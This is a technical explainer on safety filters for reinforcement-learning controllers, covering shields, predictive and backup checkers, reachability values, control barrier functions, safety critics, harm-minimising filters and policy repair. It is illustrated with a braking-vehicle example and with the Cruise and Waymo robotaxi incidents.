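A shield needs a finite list of states, but a vehicle's distance and speed can take any value. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use this requirement to distinguish shields from safety filters, which work directly on the original system. One kind of filter uses a dynamics model to predict what can follow from the current state and leaves most other states unexamined.

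Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, describe a checker of this kind. Its inputs are a dynamics model f, a function φ that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones, and a horizon of T steps. At each step, it does the following:

1. It simulates the policy π for T steps from the present state x₀. If every simulated state is safe, the policy's action passes.
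2. Otherwise, it looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(T−1) that meets three conditions:
   - x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t) for every step, so the plan obeys the dynamics model.
   - φ(x_t) ≤ 0 for t = 1 to T, so every state along the way is safe.
   - u₀ = π(x₀), so the plan begins with the policy's action.

If such a sequence exists, the checker accepts the policy's action. If none exists, the checker drops the last condition and searches again, then replaces the policy's action with the first action of the new sequence.

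If the second search fails too, a violation within T steps is inevitable according to the model.

The vehicle heading for the wall shows why step 2 is necessary. At 40 metres from the wall and 15 m/s, a policy that never brakes fails the simulation, because 30 steps of coasting cover 45 metres. But the vehicle can still coast for one more step and then brake safely, and step 2 finds a plan that does this. At 23.5 metres, step 2 finds no such plan, because one more step of coasting would leave 22 metres and full braking from 15 m/s takes 23.25 metres. Step 3 then produces a plan that starts with braking.

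Any initial deceleration between about 4.2 and 5 m/s² leaves the vehicle enough room, provided that full braking follows. Zhou and colleagues require only a plan that meets the conditions, not the gentlest one, so the rate chosen depends on the solver. Their solver starts from the policy's simulated trajectory and adjusts it repeatedly, with a steep penalty for unsafe states.

A checker can approve an unsafe action if its horizon is too short. If the vehicle coasts at 23.5 metres and then brakes fully, it hits the wall at the 25th step. A checker with a horizon of 20 steps would find 20 safe states and allow the coasting, even though the vehicle could then no longer avoid the wall.

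A second form of prediction removes this weakness by requiring the plan to end in a permanently safe state. It needs a *backup controller*, such as "brake fully", and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe for ever, such as standing still in front of the wall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several versions. The simplest, *model predictive shielding*, does not need a finite model, despite its name. It simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup controller. If all the simulated states are safe and the last one is in the permanently safe set, the policy's action is used. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

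At 25 metres from the wall and 15 m/s, one step of coasting followed by full braking stops the vehicle with 0.25 metres to spare, so coasting passes the check. At 23.5 metres coasting fails, and the checker replaces it with full braking at 5 m/s². If the model is right, this will stop the vehicle in time, because the check one step earlier tested the same manoeuvre. In general, the checker accepts an action only if it has tested an escape that works from the state the action leads to. A horizon that is too short now makes the checker too cautious. The vehicle needs more than 20 steps to stop from 15 m/s, so a 20-step check would reject coasting at any distance.

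The drawback is that the checker tests the backup controller's abilities instead of the policy's. Suppose the policy is steering around an obstacle and would clear it easily, but the backup controller can only brake in a straight line. The checker still interrupts the manoeuvre if braking after one more step would end in a collision. Kim and colleagues describe a method called *gatekeeper* that reduces this problem by testing many possible times for switching to the backup controller. If braking would work after two seconds of steering, when the obstacle is no longer ahead, gatekeeper lets the policy continue. Model predictive shielding is the special case that tests only the earliest switching time.

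Könighofer and colleagues see an advantage in shields over model predictive shielding. A shield can let the agent choose among all the safe actions, while model predictive shielding replaces an unsafe action with one particular safe action.

### A safety margin for every state

Some checkers calculate how safe each state is, as well as whether it is safe. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the vehicle's distance from the wall, with negative numbers for unsafe states. The *reachability value* V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if it acts as safely as possible. At 23.5 metres from the wall and 15 m/s, V is 0.25, because full braking stops the vehicle a quarter of a metre from the wall. At 22 metres and the same speed, V is −1.25. A negative value means failure is inevitable.

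The *safety Bellman equation* links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the smallest margin after the best available action. The corresponding equation in ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long good run can make up for one bad moment, which the minimum in the safety equation prevents.

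The equation can also account for disturbances such as wind. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) let an opponent choose the worst disturbance after seeing the action. The shield uses the same game, but with the mark "dangerous" instead of a number. In the six-cell example without slipping, if g is −1 in the pit and 1 in every other cell, then V = −1 in cells 0 and 1, and V = 1 in cells 2 to 5.

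A grid-based program can solve the equation for a system with few variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network on recorded transitions, repeatedly adjusting its estimate for one state to fit its estimate for the next. The plain equation is unsuitable for this training because it can have several solutions. In the six-cell example, V = −1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, which would wrongly imply that every cell is doomed.

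Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) × g(x) + γ × min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. Each update now multiplies the difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so there is only one solution and repeated updates approach it.

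Discounting also distorts the value, because it gives weight to the good margins before the failure. With γ = 0.99, the vehicle that is bound to fail at 22 metres and 15 m/s gets a value of about +1 instead of −1.25, so a checker would count the state as safe. With γ = 0.999, the value is about −1, which has the right sign. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ and raises it towards 1.

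*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this compromise. Each update uses the worst margin over a random number of steps ahead in a recorded run, so it relies less on the network's estimate for the next state. On humanoid robots, this marked the boundary between safe and unsafe states more accurately than the discounted one-step method. The values apply to one fixed policy, so a bad value means that this policy will fail, although another action might still save the robot.

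Given the best achievable value for each state, the checker passes an action if the next state has a value of zero or more. Oh and colleagues define a *perfect* safety filter as one whose output is always safe and that never changes an action that was already safe. This definition determines when the filter intervenes but not which safe action it substitutes. At 23.5 metres, the filter could pick full braking, which has the highest value, or braking at about 4.2 m/s², which is the safe action closest to the policy's.

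### Changing the action as little as possible

Rao and colleagues note that a filter that waits until the last safe moment can make the motion jittery, because it interrupts the policy each time the policy tries to cross the boundary of the safe set. *Control barrier functions* avoid this by slowing the approach to the boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed an early form of the method, intended for cars, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

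A barrier function h assigns a number to each state. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines the safe set as the states where h is zero or more. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

If α is 1 per second, h may fall at 15 metres per second when it is 15 metres, but only at 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe set. (In the general form, any suitable increasing function of h can take the place of α × h.)

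Among the actions that satisfy this limit, the filter chooses the one nearest to the policy's action. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the choice as an optimisation problem. With u for the action and u_policy for the policy's proposal, the filter solves

minimise ½ × ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the limit on h.

The double bars denote distance, so the filter finds the smallest change that makes the action acceptable. For many physical systems, the action's effect on the rate of change of h is proportional to the action. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, a standard type that computers can solve quickly.

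For the vehicle, a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/10, the room that full braking would leave if the brakes acted continuously and not in steps of a tenth of a second. Its rate of change is −v − (v × a)/5, and rearranging the limit gives

a ≤ 5 × (α × h/v − 1).

If the policy wants to coast at 15 m/s and α is 1 per second, the filter responds as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Filter's action |
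|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 17.5 m | Coasting passes |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | Coasting just passes |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter starts braking gently at 37.5 metres, while a perfect filter would wait until about 23.5 metres. Raising α gives the policy more freedom but makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With α = 10, for example, the filter allows coasting down to 24 metres.

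The hard part is finding h. The function h = d − v²/10 works because it includes the braking limit. Using h = d fails because braking has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. Using h = d − v keeps the speed in metres per second below the distance in metres, but at 15 metres and 15 m/s it requires braking at 15 m/s², three times what the vehicle can do. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study such conflicts between safety conditions and the limits of brakes or motors, which leave the quadratic program without a solution.

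The filter can compute h automatically from a backup controller. In the *backup barrier function* method that Kim and colleagues review, the filter simulates the backup controller and sets h to the smallest margin along the simulated path, including a margin for ending in the permanently safe set. For a vehicle whose backup is full braking, the distance part of h is again d − v²/10. Unlike model predictive shielding, this method uses the backup controller only for the calculation, and the vehicle carries out the acceptable action nearest to the policy's.

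Even small changes to each action can keep a controller from completing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that always reaches its target may no longer do so once a filter modifies it. The filtered system can come to rest somewhere else, and in some cases it returns there after a small push. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle when its target is directly behind the obstacle, because stopping is the safe action closest to driving forward.

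### Learning danger from past failures

The methods so far need a dynamics model, a measured margin, or both, but sometimes neither is available. It may be easy to see that a robot has fallen or dropped an object but hard to specify the states and actions that lead to that failure. A *safety critic* is a neural network that learns from experience to predict such failures.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) label each recorded state x with I(x) = 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not. The critic Q(x, a) estimates the probability of a future failure after action a, counting later failures somewhat less. Its Bellman equation is

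Q(x, a) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) × γ × E[Q(x′, a′)],

where x′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there, and E denotes the average over what might happen. If x is a failure, Q is 1. Otherwise, Q is the discounted average risk one step later. Training adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded steps.

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker also learned from examples, but a person had to stop each dangerous action just before the catastrophe. A critic needs a label only on the failure itself, because the equation propagates the risk back to earlier actions. The discount factor γ limits how far back it reaches. If the vehicle coasts at 23.5 metres and then brakes fully, it crashes 25 steps later. Although the crash is certain, the critic's risk estimate for coasting should be 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, with γ = 0.99, and only about 0.07 with γ = 0.9.

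The checker accepts an action if its estimated risk is at most a chosen limit, ε. In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the checker sets that probability to zero for every action whose risk exceeds ε. The policy then samples from the remaining actions, so the replacement is one it might have chosen anyway. This method only works if at least one of the policy's likely actions is safe.

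*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy to choose the replacement action. The *task policy* learns to maximize the reward, and the *recovery policy* learns to choose actions with low estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. In a test with a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, this method traded off task successes against violations three times as efficiently as the next best method.

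Training the critic requires examples of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues collect them in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulation, and then use the critic while the policy learns a riskier task. Thananjeyan and colleagues start with recorded violations, which can come from controlled demonstrations or from the robot's earlier work on other tasks.

The behaviour in those recordings affects what the critic learns. If a reckless policy produced them, even a careful action can look dangerous because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which the checker was already blocking risky actions. The critic then estimates how likely a failure is if the checker remains in place, which is more useful than an estimate without it.

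### The four mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Input | Form of guarantee | Substitute action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model and a formal specification; a probabilistic shield also needs transition probabilities | No violation under any behaviour the model allows; with probabilities, the risk of each permitted action is at most 1/δ times the lowest available risk over the horizon | The policy chooses from a list, or the shield uses a fixed safe action or the first safe one in the policy's ranking |
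| Prediction | A dynamics model, a test for unsafe states and a horizon; the backup version also needs a backup controller and a permanently safe set | According to the model, a safe plan exists for T steps; with a backup controller, a tested route to permanent safety exists | The first action of a safe plan, or the backup controller's action |
| Reachability value or barrier function | A safety margin or barrier function and a dynamics model; recorded transitions can replace the model when a network learns the values | The system stays in the safe set for ever if the function is valid and the model is right; a learned function gives only an estimate | The action with the highest value, or the acceptable action nearest to the policy's |
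| Safety critic | Recorded states and actions, with labels for failures | The estimated, discounted probability of failure is at most ε, without proof | Another action from the policy, or the recovery policy's action |

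## When does a state have a safe fallback action, and what if it has none?

A checker can help only if the state still has a *fallback action*, an action after which the system can stay safe forever. At 15 m/s, the vehicle has one at 23.5 metres from the wall but none at 22 metres.

### Which states a checker can save

The *maximal feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy can stay safe forever. Oh and colleagues define it as the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. A set of states is controlled-invariant if each state in it has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set. The states in the maximal feasible set are exactly those with a fallback action. For a finite model, this set is the same as a shield's winning region.

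This set depends on what the system can physically do and on the specification. The states from which a particular policy stays safe without help form the *policy's feasible set*, which is usually smaller. To find it, Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, start with all the states that are safe at the moment, remove each state from which the policy's action leads out of the set, and repeat the removal until nothing changes. The calculation resembles the one for a shield, except that each state has only one action, the policy's.

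A *recoverable state* lies outside the policy's feasible set, but some other actions lead safely back into the set in a finite time. In these states, a checker can take over, bring the system back into the feasible set, and return control to the policy.

A vehicle travelling at speed v that brakes continuously at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, full braking at 5 m/s² stops the vehicle in 40 metres. If the policy starts braking as soon as it detects the wall, but always at 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 66.7 metres.

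| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Result of the policy's braking | Result of full braking | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Stops 13.3 m short of the wall | Stops 40 m short | In the policy's feasible set, so no correction is necessary |
| 50 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s | Stops 10 m short | Recoverable |
| 30 m | Hits the wall at 14.8 m/s | Hits the wall at 10 m/s | Outside the maximal feasible set |

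The override at 50 metres can end before the vehicle stops. After 1.55 seconds of full braking, the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall and travelling at 12.2 m/s. From there, braking at 3 m/s² is just enough to stop in time, so the checker can return control to the policy. A real checker would keep control a little longer to leave a margin.

Guan and Li express recoverability as a number G between 0 and 1. It is 1 in the policy's feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. In all other states,

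G(x) = β × max over a of G(f(x, a)),

where f(x, a) is the state that follows action a and β is a number slightly below 1. Each step on the way back multiplies the result by β, so a state that is n steps from the policy's feasible set has G = βⁿ. With β = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the vehicle at 50 metres has a G of about 0.85. At 30 metres, G is 0. A positive G therefore means that intervening can succeed, and the action with the highest G gives the fastest return. Guan and Li use this to edit a policy only in recoverable states.

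Some states in the maximal feasible set are not recoverable. In the six-cell game, a policy that always chooses "left" ends up in the pit from every cell, so its feasible set is empty and the robot has no state to return to. A shield can still keep the robot safe in cells 2 to 5, but it must keep blocking the policy for as long as the robot runs. Guan and Li found similar states in a simulated motorway scene. From some positions on the slip road, a car could drive safely forever but could not get back to the states the original policy could handle.

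### How delay uses up the distance

The calculation so far assumes that full braking starts at once. If the corrector takes t seconds to react and the vehicle coasts in the meantime, the distance it needs is

v × t + v²/(2b).

Suppose, for illustration, that a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and a checker takes 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, adding reaction distance to braking distance, the person needs 30 + 40 = 70 metres to stop the vehicle and the checker needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres. With 50 metres left, only the checker can stop the vehicle in time. If the policy is already braking at 3 m/s² while the person reacts, the person needs 50.7 metres, which is still slightly too much.

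The person also has to decide with less information. At 70 metres, a policy that is about to brake gently looks the same as one that is about to coast into the wall. The gentle policy needs only 66.7 metres to stop, so interrupting it would be a false alarm. But a person who waits to see which policy it is will be too late to stop the coasting one.

Delay makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed, because the distance covered during the delay is proportional to the speed, while the braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. At 5 m/s, full braking takes 2.5 metres, the person's delay adds 7.5 metres, and the checker's adds half a metre.

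Even a short delay doesn't help if the decisive error comes long before the failure. Saunders and colleagues noted this about lost points in Pong.

### Proving in advance that a safe action exists

A checker that first discovers during operation that it has no safe action has discovered it too late. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for such gaps before deployment. They call a shield *proper* if it can always return an action that meets the specification. Formally, a proper shield is a function ζ such that

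φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) is true for every observation o and every memory h.

Here φ is the specification, a is the action the policy proposes, and h is the information the shield has stored about a run that has not yet broken the specification.

A specification that allows such a shield is *realizable*. This is a stronger property than being *satisfiable*:

- A specification is satisfiable if there are some observations and some actions that together meet it.
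- It is realizable if, whatever the observations turn out to be, the system can choose actions that meet it.

The rule "after this action, the vehicle must still be able to stop before the wall" is satisfiable, because full braking meets it when the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The rule is not realizable if the vehicle can also be 30 metres from the wall at the same speed, because no action meets it there.

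An engineer can make the rule realizable by limiting the situations the vehicle can get into. Suppose its sensors always detect a wall from at least 60 metres away. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the checker can guarantee a stop from any speed up to 24 m/s, at which the vehicle travels 2.4 metres during the delay and 57.6 metres while braking. A speed limit of 24 m/s on open road therefore makes the rule realizable. A person with a delay of 1.5 seconds would need a limit of about 18 m/s. Neither limit covers an obstacle that first appears closer than 60 metres.

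Kim and colleagues automate this reasoning for systems with continuous states and actions. Their program takes the dynamics, the safety rules and the range of possible observations. It treats the observations and the shield's memory as an opponent's moves and looks for a safe action in response to each, much as in the game behind an ordinary shield. Rules that refer to earlier values can make this check run forever. To guarantee that it finishes, the researchers rewrite those rules to predict the next state from the current state and action, which requires a deterministic model of the variables that matter for safety.

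They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to use 23 distance readings to reach a target among obstacles in unknown positions. At each step, the robot turned by a chosen angle and then moved by a chosen distance. The collision rules stopped it from turning when an obstacle was too close and from moving further than the free space ahead. The robot could satisfy these rules by standing still, but it would then never reach the target, so they added a rule against loops, which forbade it to repeat a recent action in the same place. Two actions counted as the same if they fell into the same cell of a grid.

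The rule against loops can block every safe action. Before running the realizability check, the researchers tried nine combinations of memory length and grid size and counted how many of 500 runs left the shield with no permitted action.

| Steps the shield remembers | Action grid of size 3 | Size 5 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The combination of 100 steps and size 30 never failed in testing, but the realizability check showed that it could. This is a good reason to use proof as well as testing, because 500 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6% per run, with 95% confidence.

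When its rules were realizable, the shield prevented collisions with little loss in performance. One fully trained policy reached the target in 87% of runs and collided in 3%. The collision rules eliminated the collisions without changing the success rate. The rule against loops raised the success rate to 90%, and choosing the safe action closest to the one the policy chose raised it to 92%.

The researchers also made this policy dangerous by removing its distance readings, after which it collided in 78% of runs and succeeded in 22%. The collision rules alone eliminated collisions and raised the success rate to 40%, but the robot often swung back and forth until time ran out. With the full shield, it reached the target in 69% of runs.

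However, about 1% of the runs with the full shield ended in a collision because the robot's distance beams missed part of an obstacle. The proof covered every possible set of readings, but not obstacles that the readings missed. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the limited number of beams and expect that more beams would prevent them. In a second simulation, the shield knew the positions of all four moving robots and eliminated every collision. Without the shield, 35% to 49% of runs ended in a collision.

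If the proof fails, engineers have to change the rules, the system or the range of observations they assume. In the robot's case, they could shorten the memory or use a finer grid. The check can reject a specification that would have worked, because it covers all states, including some that a shielded robot might never reach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they can't guarantee how quickly the shield finds its safe action. A vehicle 42 metres from the wall needs the action within a tenth of a second.

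### What to do when every action is unsafe

A safety proof applies only while its assumptions hold. Oh and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires every run to start in the maximal feasible set, but a hard push, a missed obstacle or a worn brake can leave a real system outside it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirement where possible. If the system has already left the winning region, the paper suggests taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action still available.

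Lowering the requirement works best at the design stage, for example by limiting a risk that no shield can rule out. But a weaker rule may give few additional states an acceptable action. If the vehicle is allowed to touch the wall at up to 5 m/s, it needs 37.5 metres to brake from 20 m/s, rather than 40 metres, so at 30 metres it still has no acceptable action.

The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues chooses the least risky action, which helps when the actions carry different risks. In the state at 30 metres, a crash is certain whatever the vehicle does, so a checker that measures only the probability of a crash cannot rank the actions. But the vehicle would hit the wall at 20 m/s if it coasted and at 10 m/s, with a quarter of the energy, if it braked fully.

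An earlier warning can keep the system from reaching a state with no safe fallback. The person in the vehicle would need the warning more than 70 metres from the wall. Many of these warnings would be false alarms, which are especially harmful when the policy is already good.

If the warning also fails, the remaining aim is to reduce the harm, so the checker needs a measure of how bad each failure would be.

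### Choosing the least harmful failure

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety filter that also works when no safe action exists. It uses a harm function h(x), which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, with higher values for worse violations. The *peak harm* of a run is the highest value h reaches.

A state is in the maximal feasible set if at least one policy can keep the peak harm at or below zero. In these states, the aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the peak harm within that limit. In all other states, the aim is to make the peak harm as low as possible.

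A neural network, the safety critic, estimates the lowest peak harm that is still achievable after an action:

Q(x, a) = max{ h(x), min over a′ of Q(f(x, a), a′) }.

This is the safety Bellman equation with harm in place of the safety margin, so the maximum and minimum swap. The critic learns from recorded transitions and needs no dynamics model. A second network learns to propose low-harm actions, which avoids a search over all possible actions.

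A third network is the filter itself. It receives the policy's action u_policy and puts out an action u. Training adjusts it to make this sum as small as possible:

‖u − u_policy‖² + λ × max{ 0, Q(x, u) + δ }.

The first part measures how much the filter changes the policy's action. The second part is the predicted peak harm plus a small safety margin δ, or zero if that sum is negative. λ sets how much weight harm gets relative to the change in the action.

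If the policy's action is safe enough, the best choice is to keep it, because both parts are then zero. If only other actions are safe, a large λ pushes the filter towards a safe action close to the policy's. If no action is safe, the second part stays above zero for every action, and a large λ pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm. The filter needs neither a test for such states nor a separate emergency controller.

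Zhang and colleagues also give a bound on the extra harm. Let u_λ be the action that makes the sum smallest, and let u_min be the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. When no action is safe, comparing the sums for these two actions gives

λ × (Q(x, u_λ) − Q(x, u_min)) ≤ ‖u_min − u_policy‖² − ‖u_λ − u_policy‖².

The right-hand side can't exceed D², where D is the greatest distance between any two available actions. Therefore,

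Q(x, u_λ) ≤ Q(x, u_min) + D²/λ.

For the vehicle, whose braking ranges from 0 to 5 m/s², D² is 25. With λ = 1,000, the predicted peak harm is at most 0.025 above the minimum, in the units of h. The bound applies to predicted harm, so it doesn't protect against errors in the critic's predictions. It also assumes that the filter finds the exact best action, which a trained network only approximates.

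The first test of FAITH used a problem whose best solution is known exactly. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, although the reward favours positions outside that range. A violation was unavoidable from 350 of the 4,096 random starting states. The point stayed safe from all the others. The average peak harm from the 350 was 0.1499, the same as for the exact solution.

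When the researchers cut the maximum of the weight λ to a quarter, almost no run from a safe starting state stayed safe, and the average peak harm from the hopeless states rose to 0.33.

The main tests simulated the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, near a region that represented a person. The harm function measured how deeply any part of the robot entered this region. In both tasks the robot had to walk at a given speed and direction, and in one it was also pushed at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a walking policy without a filter and with a barrier-function filter at four settings. The barrier filter used a simplified model of the robot and could change only the walking command.

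| Result over 4,096 runs | No filter | Barrier filter, range over four settings | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: safe runs | 80.37% | 94.80–99.95% | 99.95% |
| Walking: average reward | 2,428 | 2,094–2,373 | 2,365 |
| Push: safe runs | 21.53% | 60.11–84.52% | 85.45% |
| Push: average reward | 123 | 116–117 | 80 |
| Push: average peak harm in runs where every method failed | 0.253 | 0.165–0.175 | 0.153 |

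In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the two safest barrier settings. It kept 97% of the reward the policy earned without a filter, while those settings kept 86% and 90%.

The push task is an example of minimising harm. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance and stayed clear of the region. After a strong one, it gave up its balance and fell away from the region, which partly explains the low reward. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as unsafe, because their specification was written to protect the person. The robot also shielded its head and hands as it fell, because its reward penalised hard contact with those parts.

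In the push task, FAITH led the best barrier setting by only about 38 runs out of 4,096, which could be chance. The difference in peak harm, 0.153 against 0.165, is also small compared with the variation between runs. FAITH's improvement over having no filter is much clearer.

The researchers also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of the person. The robot behaved in the same two ways, but they collected no statistics on safety or harm. Their measure of harm leaves out impact force and injury, so a fast blow that reaches five centimetres into the region counts as less harmful than a slow lean that reaches ten.

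### Is it safe to just stop?

Many designs avoid these calculations by choosing one emergency action in advance, usually stopping. Stopping is reasonable for the vehicle in front of the wall, because a stationary vehicle can't hit it. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback action has to be a manoeuvre.

Even on a road, braking can be the wrong choice. Guan and Li simulated a recorded scene in which a car approached a red light and another car pulled out from the side. The original policy kept slowing down and collided with the other car. The edited policy took over three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. It passed the other car with 53 centimetres to spare. The other driver might have reacted, but the simulated car followed its recorded path. Guan and Li's definition of an unsafe state covered collisions and leaving the drivable area, so speeding up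 towards a red light did not count as unsafe.

Two robotaxi incidents in San Francisco show how emergency actions can fail outside a simulation. Cruise traced its accident to collision-detection software, and Waymo traced its stoppages largely to a procedure for consulting remote staff. Neither company mentioned reinforcement learning in its account, but a checker for a learned policy would need the same kinds of emergency action.

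On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had programmed its cars to stay put or pull over after a collision, depending on the circumstances. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged the pedestrian with it.

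In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

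The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal. The right action here was to stay put, but choosing it required detecting that a person was underneath the car. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them. Cruise later changed the software so that the car would have remained stationary in this situation.

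The corrector also acted too late in this accident. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). According to Koopman, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Cruise wrote in its recall report that the car "braked aggressively", but the data Koopman cites show hard braking only after the impact.

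Almost five seconds before the impact, the software had already predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them. It took no precautions because it did not consider collisions between other road users.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi should at least have had to get permission from remote staff before moving again. But waiting for staff can cause delays, as it did on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests to staff created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

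Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark lights. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

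Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car, but it works less well when hundreds of cars need it at once, because they all depend on the same staff. Waymo had roughly 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. Even if all of them had worked only on this area, each would have had to look after about 12 cars.

A stationary car can obstruct emergency services and public transport, even though it is almost ideal under a specification that covers only collisions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly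 on hold.

The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded, but concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

If a specification forbade blocking an emergency vehicle, stopping in a traffic lane would no longer always be a safe fallback. The car would need somewhere to pull over and, as the Cruise accident showed, a way to check that pulling over was safe.

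Waymo introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests for help.

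## How are a checker's overrides turned into a better policy?

Each override records a state in which the policy chose badly and an action that was safe there. DAgger gets such pairs from a person, but a checker produces them during normal operation. Zhou and colleagues use a checker that looks for a safe plan starting with the policy's own action, and they introduced policy repair to train on the resulting pairs.

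They didn't rely on the checker alone for safety, since frequent switching between it and the policy can make a vehicle weave from side to side, and the checker is slow. In their driving test, the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The policy chose one in 0.0003 seconds, but the checker's optimisation took 0.39 seconds on average. A simulator can pause until the checker finishes, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about three metres in that time.

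### Copying the checker

Let C(x, a) be the action that the system carries out when the policy proposes action a in state x and the checker has judged it. Repair means finding network weights θ for which

C(x, π_θ(x)) = π_θ(x)

in as many states as possible, so that the checker rarely intervenes. The formula in Zhou and colleagues' definition has a misprint. It minimises this agreement, which would select the policy that the checker overrides most often, but their explanation makes clear that they meant to maximise it.

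Their simplest method, *naive repair*, is a loop:

1. The policy and the checker control the system together for a number of runs. A log records each state and the action the system carried out, which is the policy's own action or, after an override, the checker's.
2. If the log contains no override, the procedure stops and returns the policy.
3. Otherwise, the new records join all the earlier ones, and the network trains to reproduce the recorded actions.
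4. The procedure returns to step 1 with the new policy, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The method keeps adding to its collection of records, as DAgger does. Unlike in DAgger, the checker's action goes to the motors as well as into the log, so the system stays safe while it collects data, as long as the checker's model is right. The log also includes the policy's approved actions, which helps the network keep its old behaviour where that was harmless. The method needs the policy's weights but not its original training data or reward, so it also works on a policy that someone else trained.

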